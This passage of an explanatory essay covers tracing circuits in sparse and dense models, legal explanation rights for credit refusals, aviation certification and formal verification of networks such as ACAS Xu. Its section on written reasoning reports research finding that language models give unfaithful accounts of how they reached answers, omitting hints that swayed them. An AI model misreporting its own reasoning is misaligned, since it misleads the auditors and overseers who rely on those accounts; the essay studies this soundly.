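A programmer could check one column against the other, which is rarely possible with the products of training. But the correspondence is narrower than it looks. The rule covers every string, while the task includes only strings that open immediately after a bracket, because the model's vocabulary treats the bracket and the quotation mark as one symbol. Only some of the nodes kept the same meaning throughout the training text. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its main parts and the rest of the network, so the other 32 presumably serve other purposes.

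### Counting brackets

The second circuit decides whether to end a Python list with one closing bracket or two, based on whether the list is inside another list. A programmer would keep a count, adding one at each opening bracket and subtracting one at each closing bracket.

Certain channels are active at each opening bracket, and an attention head averages their signal over all the text so far. The model uses this average instead of keeping a count. A second attention head compares the average with a threshold, and if the average is above it, the model closes two brackets.

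Unlike a count, an average depends on length. Suppose an opening bracket gives a signal of 1, everything else gives 0, and the threshold for closing two brackets instead of one is an average of 0.15. With two opening brackets in ten tokens (words or fragments of text), the average is 0.2, so the model correctly closes two. If the list grows to forty tokens with no more opening brackets, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one.

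Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, and the unpruned model did fail on long lists. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

This is better evidence than the keep-and-remove test provides, because the prediction concerned inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit and could easily have been wrong. A trace that helps an auditor anticipate problems in untested cases is also more useful than one that only describes a case she already has.

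The model is more complicated than this description. A second attention layer repeated much of the averaging. The researchers removed it by hand and adjusted the strength of the first layer to compensate. The six channels in their account have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. They thought the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task to guide them. They only partly understood the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

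None of these circuits fully passes causal scrubbing. In the researchers' early experiments, even the half of the test that covers irrelevant parts was much harder to pass than a test that fixes those parts at their average values.

### What sparsity costs

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run, partly because AI processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on other work, which includes most computation on weights scattered among zeros.

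Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect it to close. They had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they warn that complex behaviour in larger models might need enormous circuits or have no simple description. They hope to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, so that researchers could study them for patterns that recur in ordinary models.

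To connect the two kinds of model more directly, the researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with extra layers to translate between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second attempt, on a different task, had a weaker effect.

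### Attribution graphs for dense models

The language models in common use are dense, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it must spread each concept over many of them.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers get round this. They train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's ordinary neurons. Its units, called features, far outnumber those neurons, but only a few are active at a time. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is active, so they would label one that is active in passages about Texas "Texas".

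The transcoder only roughly imitates the original model. For a small 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, after the researchers excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore copy the original model's attention patterns and add error terms that make up for whatever the features miss. With these corrections, the output matches the original exactly, however badly the features describe the model, so the match is not evidence that the description is right.

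Fixing the attention patterns makes influence a matter of addition. The strength of an edge from one feature to another is

activity of the first feature × weight between them

If the "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.4 to "say Austin", it contributes 0.8. All the contributions to "say Austin", including those from the error terms, add up to its input. The result is an attribution graph, a map of what contributed to one output on one prompt.

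The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains about a fifth less of the behaviour, but tens of thousands of edges often remain. Researchers then group similar features by hand to get a diagram they can read.

The diagram is only a hypothesis about the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested one such diagram for a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in Claude itself, the "Texas" features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered Sacramento. That result is hard to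 explain unless the model uses an intermediate step for the state.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so an auditor with one disputed output would probably not get an explanation. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those show only a small fraction of what the model does. The error terms have no interpretation, and because the method copies the attention patterns, it can't show why the model moved information from one word to another.

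Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces the graphs for models with public weights, so other researchers can check the method. According to Neuronpedia, a group that included researchers from Google DeepMind and EleutherAI has replicated and extended the work.

### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a good subject for tracing because everyone knows how a person would do it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph contains several parallel paths. One works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Others estimate the sum at somewhere near 92. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

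The path for the last digit uses features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs an intermediate step of this kind. Suppose that a single unit tried to detect every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. Its input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

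since both sides contain the same four contributions. If the unit is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both inputs on the left are positive. At least one input on the right must then be positive too, and the unit would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

The researchers tested the paths by reversing the signal from particular features. When they suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36, Claude answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. If the model were doubling the remaining digit, suppressing the 9 in 59 would have produced 92, but it produced 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers, though the experiments do support the broader claim that the model handles the last digit and the approximate size separately.

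When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Nothing like that appears in the graph. Most explanations of addition in the model's training text presumably describe carrying, so a model could learn to give that explanation without using the method. Its written account of a calculation therefore can't replace a trace of the computation.

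### Splitting the model's own weights

A transcoder takes a lot of data to train, and there is always a risk that a pattern in its features belongs to the transcoder and not to the model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the model's own weights. They approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two matrices that consist largely of zeros:

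W ≈ AB

Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit that takes a few inputs and affects a few outputs. Researchers can keep or remove each unit separately. Yan and colleagues score a task by how strongly the model favours right answers over wrong ones. They then put numbers on both halves of the test:

sufficiency = score with only the circuit kept ÷ score before any removal

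necessity = score before any removal − score with the circuit removed

If the score is 4 at the start, 3.6 with only the circuit and 0.5 without it, sufficiency is 0.9 and necessity is 3.5.

They tested this on GPT-2 Small, several Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3.5-27B. Their circuits needed fewer connections than transcoder circuits to reach the same targets, and the method needed less than 1% as much data. In one GPT-2 circuit for a task about which number is greater, four of the six units they examined responded to numbers or quantities, and the other two seemed to respond to syntax or names.

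However, they split only one matrix in the 27-billion-parameter model. A circuit found there traces only one step of the calculation behind a decision. They replaced all 48 main weight matrices only in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019.

Yan and colleagues also trained their own sparse model using a version of OpenAI's method. On two of the four tasks, removing the model's circuits barely lowered the score or even raised it, so those circuits were not necessary. This suggests that sparse weights alone don't guarantee circuits that pass the test. It doesn't refute Gao and colleagues, who used different tasks and also limited how many units could be active at once, which Yan and colleagues did not.

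### When several circuits pass

Even a circuit that passes both halves of the test may have rivals. Suppose that training had produced three identical copies of unit C in the loan network, each with a weight of one third, and that the lender refuses anyone whose output is above 0.7. The complete network makes the same decisions as before. Now take any two of the copies as the proposed circuit and fix whatever is switched off at its average:

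| | Borrower 7 | Borrower 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep two copies, switch off the rest | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Switch off those two copies, keep the rest | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Borrower 8 is above the threshold in the top row and below it in the bottom row, so the pair is both sufficient and necessary. All three possible pairs meet both conditions. A researcher who found one and called it *the* circuit for refusals would be wrong, even though every measurement was correct. The extra attention layer in the bracket model is an example of this kind of repetition in practice.

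The choice of units creates a bigger problem. A calculation that uses two quantities can always be rewritten in terms of their sum and difference. For example,

3 × missed + large = 2 × (missed + large) + (missed − large)

Both sides give the same answer for every applicant, but only a circuit built from one of them contains a unit for missed payments. Yan and colleagues similarly rewrote a matrix from GPT-2 Small in two other exactly equivalent ways, one of which used random directions. Circuits built from those units could preserve or destroy the behaviour to the same degree as their original ones, but needed more connections. Because even randomly chosen units can pass the test, it can't establish that a circuit's units are the natural ones. A smaller circuit is easier to read, but the model doesn't necessarily work in the way that is shortest to describe.

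A related weakness of learned features is that they can vary with the random seed used in training. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders. Two researchers who apply the same method to the same model can therefore get different features, and so different circuits.

How much this matters depends on the question. All three pairs of copies in the loan network ignore the applicant's address, so an auditor worried about addresses could use any of them. But circuits built from different units may lead the auditor to different conclusions. One might contain a unit that somebody labels "neighbourhood", while another spreads the same information over forty units that nobody can label. A researcher who stops at the first circuit that passes won't know whether another would change the auditor's conclusion.

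## What an auditor can accept as an account of a decision

An engineer may want a trace, the list of steps that led a network from a loan application to a refusal. Even a perfect trace would not settle most disputes about a refused loan, because other people want different things from an explanation. The applicant may want to know the factors, the facts that made a difference to the result. A judge may ask for a justification, a good reason why those facts should count against anyone. The applicant may also need grounds for contesting the refusal, such as proof that the lender relied on a mistaken record.

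The earlier applicant missed one payment, has no guarantor and would repay more than a third of income. The loan tree's trace has two steps, and the factors are the missed payment and the lack of a guarantor. The applicant could contest the first with a bank statement showing that the payment arrived on time, which would turn the refusal into an offer of a smaller loan. Finding a guarantor would send the application to a loan officer.

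The tree contains no justification for its questions, so the lender would have to use repayment records or a policy to show why one missed payment in a year should matter. An auditor might reject that defence even though the program had followed the tree perfectly.

| | Loan tree | Large trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Two questions and their answers | Every multiplication, or a circuit that leaves most of them out |
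| Factors | The missed payment and the lack of a guarantor | Estimates that depend on the method |
| Justification | None | None |
| Grounds for contesting | Two answers to check, and the result of changing either | Results of rerunning the network with changed inputs |

A complete trace of a network is easy to get but nearly useless. If a network has a billion weights and uses each in one multiplication, printing the trace at 50 multiplications a page would take 20 million pages.

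The factors are harder to identify because their effects depend on one another. In the two-unit network with hand-chosen weights, a borrower who wants a small loan, has missed a payment and has no guarantor gets an output of 1, a refusal. Either removing the missed payment or adding a guarantor lowers the output to 0. Each factor seems to account for the whole refusal, so assigning them shares requires choosing a convention. The loan tree has the same problem, but listing both of its factors is enough, whereas a large network may have hundreds.

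An auditor can rerun a network with one answer changed without understanding its weights, so this is a practical way to find grounds for challenging a decision. It becomes laborious when several answers matter together, since a form with 130 questions has 8,385 pairs of answers to vary. The result can also be true but unhelpful, for example that the applicant would have got the loan if they had lived at a different address.

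### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American credit law mainly requires lenders to name the factors behind a refusal. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau regulation *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. For consumer loans, the notice must give the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. The lender can't just cite its internal policy or say that the applicant's score was too low.

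The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if its connection to repayment is unclear. The applicant therefore learns what to check or dispute, but has no right under this rule to a justification.

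The commentary also describes acceptable ways to pick the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose that the pass mark is 100 and the scores are as follows:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
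| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Income | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Total | 60 | 105 | 120 |

Compared with those who just passed, the applicant is furthest behind on length of residence, by 20 points. Compared with everyone, the largest gap is 30 points, for payment history. Both are legitimate answers to the question of what mattered most, and the lender could avoid the difficulty here by disclosing both factors. (The CFPB commentary considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.)

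This arithmetic works because the scorecard gives each factor its own points. A network usually doesn't, so the lender has to estimate how much each factor contributed. If the lender takes its reasons from a surrogate tree that leaves out addresses, an applicant refused because of an old address might spend months repairing a payment record that had nothing to do with the decision.

The CFPB addressed this problem in two circulars, both of which its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 dealt with the proper use of the agency's sample forms. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* reports that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. NCLC, a consumer-law organisation,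 notes that the agency did not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents it withdrew.

The withdrawal did not repeal the regulation, which has no exception for models that are hard to explain. A lender that can't determine which factors its network used still has to send an accurate notice, so it has a legal reason to prefer a model it can interpret.

### Explanations in Europe

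SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) describes a leading European case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer wanted to know how the credit company had reached it.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that a person whose credit had been assessed automatically was entitled to an explanation. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. datenschutz-notizen, a data-protection blog, quotes the judgment as requiring a concise and intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied". People should be able to tell which of their personal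 data the system used and how far different data would have changed the result.

The judges added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. A full printout of a network's calculations would therefore fail, and an attribution graph with tens of thousands of edges probably would too. The loan tree's two-step path would pass easily. A lender with a network might meet much of the standard by rerunning it with different inputs and reporting which changes would have led to approval. But the account must describe what was "actually applied", and a list of changed outcomes doesn't necessarily reveal the principle behind them.

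Companies can still argue that an explanation would expose a trade secret. As the law firm A&O Shearman explains, a regulator or court then has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation in each case, and national law can't settle the outcome in advance. An auditor may therefore see more than the applicant does.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of significant decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The person affected can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might therefore have to explain whether a loan officer reviewed the score or simply accepted it, which no trace of the network would show.

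Whether the Act covers a system depends partly on who wrote its logic. The Act's preamble excludes systems based on rules that people alone defined to carry out operations automatically, and the European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system repeat the exclusion. The lender's hand-written tree would probably fall outside the Act, while an identical tree learned by ID3 would probably fall within it, though both are equally easy to read. The ruling on Dun & Bradstreet rests on data-protection law, which covers automated decisions regardless of who wrote the rules.

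### Certifying aircraft software

Regulators of aircraft software require more than an explanation after a failure. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on board civil aircraft, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also trace in the other direction, so that a reviewer can find the requirement behind any line of code. For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

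The loan tree's refusal rule has two conditions, a missed payment and no guarantor. Three tests are enough:

| Test | Missed payment | Guarantor | Refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the missed payment, and tests 1 and 3 only in the guarantor. If a programmer had forgotten to check for a guarantor, test 3 would have failed.

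A reviewer learns almost nothing about a trained network from the same exercise. The code that runs the two-unit network multiplies, adds and has one branch, which tests whether a unit's sum is below zero. Borrower 8 leaves unit A on and unit B off, so this single applicant exercises both outcomes of the branch. Coverage was complete before training and remains complete afterwards, although the decisions have changed. All the logic that matters is in the weights, and no requirement specifies that one of them should be 0.535.

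Engineers could trace requirements to weights if they had designed the weights, as in the threshold version of the loan tree. For trained networks, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has proposed "learning assurance", and the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been developing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation. The agency's approach moves much of the evidence from the code to the data and the training process. Developers would define the conditions in which the network is supposed to work, show that their data cover those conditions, and test the trained network on separate data. They would also check that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained.

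This gives an auditor documents to examine and a reason to reject careless work. If a runway detector's training data include no images of snow, for example, the auditor should be able to see the gap before the aircraft flies. But even when the data cover the expected conditions well, the auditor still can't trace a requirement to a particular piece of logic. Two networks trained on the same approved data can behave differently on an image that neither has seen.

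### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model assessed loans this way, an auditor could read what it wrote about income and missed payments without special tools. But the text is useful as a trace only if it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually determined the answer. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was unfaithful because its internal calculation had worked differently.

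In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of models' written reasoning by asking multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced its decision. The hint was often missing from the written reasoning, even when it appeared to have changed the answer.

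With this design, the experimenters don't need to understand the network, because they know which piece of information they added. A lender's auditor could do the same by submitting an application twice with only the address changed, and repeating each run several times in case the model's answers vary by chance. If the decision reliably changes with the address and the reasoning discusses only income, the reasoning has left out a factor that mattered. If the decision stays the same, she has learned only that switching between those two addresses made no difference for that applicant.

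Hints in an exam are artificial, and a model can often answer a short question without writing much down. On a long task, the model may need to write out its reasoning to reach the answer, so important steps are more likely to appear in the text. The text could still omit a preference that affected which steps the model took.

An auditor can use a model's written reasoning as a lead. If the model writes that it is marking an applicant down because of the neighbourhood, she has good cause to investigate, but if it never mentions neighbourhoods, she can't conclude that it ignored them. The reasoning may also contain a sensible argument for refusing a loan, but that isn't evidence that the argument led to the refusal.

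### Purpose, process and outcomes

Most of these difficulties arise from trying to explain individual decisions. Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that this is the wrong place to look for accountability. People build a system for a purpose and decide that it is good enough to use, so an auditor can ask them to defend that decision. They can be asked how they chose the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they know that the finished system meets the requirements. The auditor can then compare their answers with measurements of the system's effects on people.

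Kroll opposes treating an individual right to explanation as the remedy for opacity. Such a right does little to reveal discrimination against a group, and an explanation can be just as plausible when the answer is wrong. People also tend to trust answers from machines, which makes a misleading explanation more harmful.

His best example is the COMPAS reoffending score. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll notes that this gap follows mathematically from different arrest rates and a design requirement that scores correspond to risk equally well for everyone. Invented figures show how this happens:

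| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Arrested again | 50 | 30 |
| Rated high risk | 75, of whom 45 were arrested again | 25, of whom 15 were arrested again |
| Rated low risk | 25, of whom 5 were arrested again | 75, of whom 15 were arrested again |
| Wrongly rated high risk, among those not arrested again | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

In both groups, people rated high risk have a 60% chance of being arrested again, and people rated low risk have a 20% chance. Yet among people who were not arrested again, those in Group 1 were about four times as likely as those in Group 2 to have been rated high risk. Tracing one person's score would not reveal this gap, however readable the formula. An auditor needs records of outcomes to find it and knowledge of the design to explain it.

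Kroll also points out that developers can make any computer system reproducible, even one that uses random numbers, which is a good answer to anyone who claims that a decision is impossible to reconstruct. A lender that keeps each application and the exact version of its model can rerun a disputed refusal years later. A lender that doesn't keep them has chosen not to, and Kroll would call that malpractice where the system ought to be reproducible.

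His argument is less convincing when the important fact is inside the model. He imagines a credit model that has learned to score borrowers by the quality of their clothes, and says that a proper review should reject it because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. But the reviewers have to know that the model uses clothes, which is easy to find out if the data include a column for clothing and much harder if the model is a network that takes photographs as input. The pneumonia model could have passed a review of its purpose and its results on past records, because the danger was in how it used asthma.

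Kroll concedes that audits are never certain to uncover a system's mechanism and that design records rarely reach the reviewers who need them. In 2018 he thought methods for testing machine learning systems from the inside were far from settled. He points to aviation as proof that complex systems can still offer robust guarantees. However, much of the trust in aircraft software comes from tracing requirements to code, which a trained network doesn't allow.

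Measuring outcomes is also of limited use to an individual applicant. If a clerk wrongly records a missed payment, the lender's overall figures may look excellent even though the applicant was refused a loan because of the error. Kroll does regard notices of refusal as a legitimate way to check individual decisions for errors. The applicant needs to know at least the factors behind the refusal to spot the clerk's mistake.

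Kroll warned that good audit data achieve little if the authorities don't act on them, and recent changes in American credit law reveal this further weakness. An "effects test" is used to determine whether a policy that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the lender intended. In April 2026 the CFPB published a rule removing this test from its credit regulation, effective 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026) reports that the agency also closed every open examination and investigation that relied on such effects.

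The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* quotes the new commentary, which still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected characteristic if someone designed or applied them with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people on that basis. This standard fits written rules better than learned ones. If a programmer adds a question about addresses to exclude black applicants, the intention belongs to an identifiable person. But perhaps nobody intended to exclude them if a network learned from old records to use addresses, as the imaginary bank's algorithm may have done. A bank that discovered the pattern and kept the network might be easier to hold responsible, but an auditor would need the bank's internal records to establish what it knew.

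## What can be proved about learned logic

An auditor who studies a lender's past decisions can miss a fault that no applicant has triggered yet. If a stray line in the loan program refuses anyone who earns between 41,000 and 41,010 a year, a tester who tries 1,000 random incomes between 0 and 100,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a proof would have to cover those incomes too.

### Income in the loan tree

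A lender might want to promise that no one will be refused a loan because they earn more. Stated exactly, the promise is that if two applicants differ only in income, and the program approves the one who earns less, it does not refuse the one who earns more.

The tree has four endings, and only one is a refusal. The path to it checks missed payments and guarantors, not income. An approved applicant has no missed payments, and a higher income doesn't change that, so it can't lead to a refusal. It can't lead to the offer of a smaller loan either, because approval requires a repayment of at most a third of income, and that share falls as income rises. For example, a repayment of 900 is 30% of an income of 3,000 and 22.5% of an income of 4,000.

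That completes the proof for every possible income. The proof is short because the tree sorts applicants into four groups and treats everyone in a group alike. The same approach would work for a tree with 4,000 endings. A program would have to compare about 16 million pairs of endings, which a laptop can do quickly.

### A two-unit network

Now suppose that a network scores the applicants who have a clean record. Its only input, x, is monthly income in thousands, from 0 to 4. It has two ReLU units, E and F:

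risk = E − F, where E = ReLU(3 − x) and F = ReLU(2 − x)

The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 2. Can we prove that the network never refuses an applicant with a clean record?

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, passes the whole range of incomes through the network at once. As x goes from 0 to 4, 3 − x falls from 3 to −1, so E is between 0 and 3. F is between 0 and 2. The risk can't exceed the highest E minus the lowest F, which is 3 − 0 = 3. Since 3 is above 2, the proof fails, although the method hasn't found anyone whom the network would refuse. The bound is too loose because E reaches 3 only at an income of zero and F reaches 0 only at incomes of 2,000 or more, so no one can have both values.

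We can tighten the bound by splitting on F, which means treating the incomes that turn it off separately from those that turn it on:

| | F off | F on |
|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Unit E | between 0 and 1 | always on, so E = 3 − x |
| Risk | E − 0, so at most 1 | (3 − x) − (2 − x) = 1 |

The risk is at most 1 in both cases, so the network never refuses these applicants. The table also shows that earning more never raises the risk, as we proved for the tree. With F off, the risk falls or stays at zero as income rises, and with F on, it stays at 1.

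### Why the work can double

If both halves had still been too loose, we would have had to split each on E, making four cases. These cases are the same on/off patterns that make a network's equivalent tree so large, and a network with 300 units could need 2^300 of them, or about 2 × 10^90.

Part of the difficulty comes from the problem itself. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network within certain linear limits produces an output within certain other linear limits. Anyone can check a proposed input by running the network once. But a method that always found the answer quickly would also solve a huge family of other problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

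The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the aim is to choose which variables are true so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit can evaluate a clause:

clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

A clause equals 1 if at least one of its three parts is true, because the sum inside is then 1 or more and ReLU outputs 0, and it equals 0 if all three are false. The network adds up its clauses, so a puzzle with 50 clauses has a solution exactly when some input makes the total 50. A few extra units keep each input close to 0 or 1. A method that could always verify networks quickly could therefore also solve these puzzles quickly.

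The result concerns the hardest possible networks to verify, and the ones people train may be easier. Katz and colleagues tested this on an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

### From a table to 45 networks

After several midair collisions between commercial aircraft, engineers developed the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which every large commercial aircraft must now carry. For a newer system, ACAS X, a program computes the alerting logic by optimising it to reduce the chance of a collision and minimise unnecessary alerts. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, stores this logic in a large table that maps sensor readings to advice.

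The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate it, and together these need less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 ReLU units. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs. That network takes in the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading and both speeds. It scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means carry on.

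The networks also give advice for situations between the table's entries, and nobody had checked that advice. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues did not consider this enough to show that the networks had no faults.

### What Reluplex proved

Their program, also called Reluplex, searches for an input that violates a property. If it rules out every case, the property holds. To avoid splitting on all 300 units, it treats each unit's input sum and output as separate numbers and at first ignores the ReLU that connects them. The remaining equations are linear, so the simplex method, a standard technique, can solve them efficiently. Reluplex then looks for a unit whose two numbers don't fit the ReLU, corrects them, and repairs anything that change breaks. It splits on a unit only after several repairs.

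Reluplex can check whether a network that outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) can produce an output of at least 0.5 for an input between 0 and 1. It starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. To match, it raises the output of one unit, say the first, to 0.5. That unit's incoming sum is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 as well. The sum equals x, so x also becomes 0.5. The second unit's sum is then −0.5 and its output is 0, as ReLU requires. These values meet every constraint, so the answer is yes, and Reluplex did not need to split.

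Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the aircraft networks. These are seven of them:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead (two properties) | Proved for 42 networks each |
| "Clear of conflict" gets a good enough score when the intruder is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, unresolved for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" never gets the worst score in similar conditions | Proved for 1 network, violated in 35 |
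| "Strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left | Proved for the one network tested |
| No strong turn when the vertical separation is large | Unresolved for the one network tested |
| "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | Violated in the one network tested |

In the last case, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice contradicted the table. Simulations had already given signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The other 35 violations occurred because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The developers decided that this was acceptable, so the specification had ruled out behavior they were willing to allow.

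Checking the property about distant intruders took about four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million splits, far fewer than 2^300.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. For example, ReLU((x + 1) − x) equals 1 for every x in exact arithmetic. In a common 32-bit format, however, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so the computed result for that x is 0. A property proved for exact arithmetic can therefore fail when the network runs on an aircraft's computer.

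Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic to make Reluplex faster. They monitored the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such errors can be exploited in practice. They developed an efficient search for inputs that contradict a verifier's claims, and used it against a verifier that was supposed to give exact answers.

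### Whole flights

Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice. In flight, the system gives new advice every second, and each turn changes the next inputs, so the aircraft might still collide even if every property held. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that the networks prevent collisions from every starting position.

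Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof. They generously assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows advice instantly, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They worked backwards from every situation in which the two aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. For each one, they calculated where both aircraft must have been a second earlier, and kept only the positions in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no earlier positions remained or they reached one outside the system's range of about ten nautical miles. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks.

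The search found collisions in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed them without the rounding, the aircraft still came too close. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left to a strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

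Bak and Tran could prove safety only under narrower conditions, and only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs. One proof, for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Another took about a minute but assumed fixed speeds of 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder.

They also measured how well testing would have found collisions. For encounters in which the aircraft start at different altitudes, they ran 150 million random simulations, a hundred times as many as in the earlier tests. These produced about seven collisions, none with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, although the backward search had found a collision at 964 feet per second.

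The networks were an early prototype, and the table they imitate may have some of the same faults. Bak and Tran suggest that certifiers might like a system that always rounds its inputs, because a verifier can then run the network on every possible input, whatever the network's size or design. The network would behave like a large table again but take up much less memory.

### The present scale

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared verification tools every year since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The next year's results cover thirteen tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International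 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182.

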